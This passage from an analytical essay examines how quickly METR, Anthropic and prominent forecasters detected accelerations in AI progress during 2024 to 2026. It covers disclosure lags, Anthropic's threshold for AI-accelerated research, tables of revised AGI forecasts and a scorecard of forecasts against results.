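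An AI-driven acceleration may also have started later than October 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's findings that in November 2026 AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. One of its cases assumes that the figure was only 1.2 in May. In that case, most of the AI-driven speed-up came in the six months before METR announced it, so METR noticed it quickly.

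### Models, scores and declarations

Each delay in the table has three parts: the time until a model exists that shows the change, the time until somebody publishes its score, and the time until somebody concludes that the pace has changed.

Most of the delay in noticing the 2024 acceleration was spent waiting for the measures to be published. METR introduced its time-horizon measure in the same study that suggested a faster trend, and Epoch's index also dates from 2025, so nobody outside those organizations could have followed either series earlier. METR noticed the possible change as soon as it had the scores.

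In 2025 and 2026 the series existed, but company staff saw the new models first. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release. Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest, least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. Employees could have followed the rise as it happened, but outsiders learned the starting and ending rates together in June.

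Scheduled reports add a fixed lag. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events up to 15 July. The report came out on 14 August, and METR published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after the 15 July cutoff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) appeared the same day as METR's review.

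For some scores, the second delay may never end. Anthropic described its cuts to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So although outsiders can date METR's declaration, they can't work out when the evidence first justified it.

### A company's threshold as an alarm rule

Some AI companies promise to act when their models reach a stated capability. Such a threshold is an alarm rule like the Sahm rule, except that the company also collects the data, judges whether the threshold has been met and decides when to disclose it.

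In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion in its review but found the evidence inadequate, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that the argument did not account for a large acceleration short of full automation. A detection method that triggers only at full automation would miss such an acceleration.

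The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 calls its doubling threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI automating the research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

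Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February. A count of Anthropic's alarms over the year therefore includes alarms judged against two different thresholds.

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, points out that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. METR read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we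 do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that the company had already met it.

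Part of this disagreement is about how much certainty is required. In its public statement, Anthropic treated a central estimate just below 2 as falling short of a doubling. The policy's wording requires less, since the company need only "expect" the doubling and AI need only be a plausible cause. At face value, METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the true ratio about as likely to be above 2 as below it. Even odds are a poor basis for announcing that progress has doubled, but they are a very strong signal for an early warning, which has to be issued before anyone is nearly certain.

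METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which is how Lifland and colleagues arrive at 1.7. That figure would fall short if AI alone had to double the pace, but according to Cotra's summary, the policy requires only a doubling in total, with AI as the plausible explanation.

Anthropic also had reasons for caution. The staff surveys it had relied on are unreliable because people overestimate how much AI helps them. In April 2026, staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold gain very unlikely. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt put the gain at about 1.6 times, which would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times. METR's lower estimate, which included all developers'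 models, was 1.4.

METR seems to have the stronger argument about the July models, mainly because Anthropic conceded in its private report the point it denied in its public one. If the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, Anthropic's alarm was more than three months overdue by early November. If they hadn't, the company was right to wait. Most of the evidence that would settle this is redacted.

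### Who moved, when and how far

Kokotajlo and Lifland have left an unusually complete forecast record. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which each thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 50% likely to exist. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 2026 the project concentrated on an earlier milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

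| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
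| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts in the wrong direction, towards later dates, through most of 2025, while the measured pace was faster than before. Some drift towards later dates is normal. If a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, their median stays the same distance ahead, so it moves a year later for every year in which AGI doesn't arrive. But Kokotajlo's median moved almost three and a half years later between January 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's moved two and a half years later in 13 months.

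Not all of this should count as a false alarm about a slowdown. In April 2025 the two published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Progress can speed up and still fall short of a forecast that expected a larger speedup. A forecast date for AGI depends on both the current pace and the distance left, so a judge measuring how quickly forecasters detect accelerations should ask them about the pace directly.

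The 65% figure also rose as more data came in, reaching 75% in a preliminary update in July 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70% to 90%. They described their forecasts as little changed, although Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved more than half a year earlier since April.

The large revision came on 10 November, five days after METR's report. All of the update's contributors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. The contributors also reported that their August model had done badly, with even its most aggressive version giving less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7 times by November.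 On the Metaculus baseline scale, where a 50% forecast scores 0, a 4% forecast for something that happens scores −364.

That score is harsher than the forecasters deserve. They examined the question because the answer had surprised them, so the score suffers from the forecaster's dilemma, and the answer is METR's uncertain estimate. If the true total ratio is 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, the model's low probability for a speed-up of 1.7 was justified. Still, publishing the figure was useful. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz adds that he had seen it coming, but only forecasts written down with a number and a date can be scored.

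Many other forecasters revised their dates in the same sequence. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* collects forecasts from people who made at least two dated forecasts. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did, and only Todd moved to an earlier date. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Because the forecasters defined AGI in different ways and the chart groups their forecasts into four periods, it shows the direction of the revisions but not a delay in months.

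Many people changed their forecasts at once in early 2026, which suggests that they were responding to the same evidence. The AI Futures Project cited METR's revised measurements and the strength of Opus 4.6, and said that AI coding had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. By that account, its researchers noticed the 2025 acceleration within about half a year, well before METR's report showed how large it might be.

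### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Many came from LEAP, a panel that collects forecasts from AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). He had joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
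| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, on METR's measure | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

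Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and Todd had given only a 7% chance of that happening by the end of 2027. But most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

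In his account, company leaders did best and were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

The timing of the scorecard favours that conclusion, because questions that close early inflate forecasts. Several of the questions ask what AI will reach by the end of 2026. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as the result passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year ends. Todd admits that his own median forecast of $225 billion for the industry's revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high, and in October that question was still open. The 18 months also fell within a period of fast progress, when someone who always predicts rapid change will look skilled. Neither effect is large enough to explain the underestimates on FrontierMath, but the ranking of company leaders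 above experts is less certain.

Most of the forecasts were also made only once, so the scorecard measures how far off people were, not how quickly they noticed. The exception is Todd's account of his revisions. In spring 2026 he thought it "too early to tell" whether Mythos Preview had started an acceleration, and thought the most likely explanations were a fluke or an unusually large training run. He listed what would change his mind, including the next one or two big models also being above trend and Anthropic's revenue continuing to grow at its faster rate. By October he was writing that he had given too little weight to further acceleration.

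### Alarms for changes that did not come

An account of who missed the accelerations should also cover who announced changes that didn't happen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks some of the most prominent predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of 11. Of those five, the only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four that failed were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

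Three of the four failed predictions came from heads of AI companies, the group that Todd rates highest. The two records can both be right because the ledger records a miss when the deadline passes, whereas Todd asks how late the event was. The 90% prediction was Amodei's, and by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. His prediction was a false alarm if judged by its deadline, but with a margin of a year or so it counts as a slightly early detection, at least for his own company. The prediction about radiologists fails under any reasonable margin, because they are still at work.

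Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is still unresolved, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%.

There were also false alarms about slowdowns. Todd recalls people saying in early 2024 that pretraining had hit a wall, just as Epoch's index began to rise faster. When Kokotajlo moved his median back to 2028 in February 2025, he mentioned the pretraining slowdown as a likely influence. Pretraining may have slowed for a time, but overall progress did not, because reasoning training took over. A forecast can therefore be wrong even when it is based on a correct alarm about one input to AI progress.

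The accelerations may turn out to be partly false alarms about what AI can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published on real work inside the companies. He converted Epoch's scores into time horizons, which gave the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. His central estimate from OpenAI's internal data was about 12 minutes, so the benchmark-based horizon was 133 times as long. It was 177 times the figure from Google's data. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

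A difference in level doesn't show that the pace was steady, since a horizon of minutes can double as fast as one of hours. Naam's growth figures are direct evidence about the pace, but they cover four months, and even the best detector would need longer than that to detect a change of this size on Epoch's index. He also had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. If OpenAI and Google keep publishing internal horizons, a year of that data would test whether the speed-up on benchmarks extends to ordinary research work.
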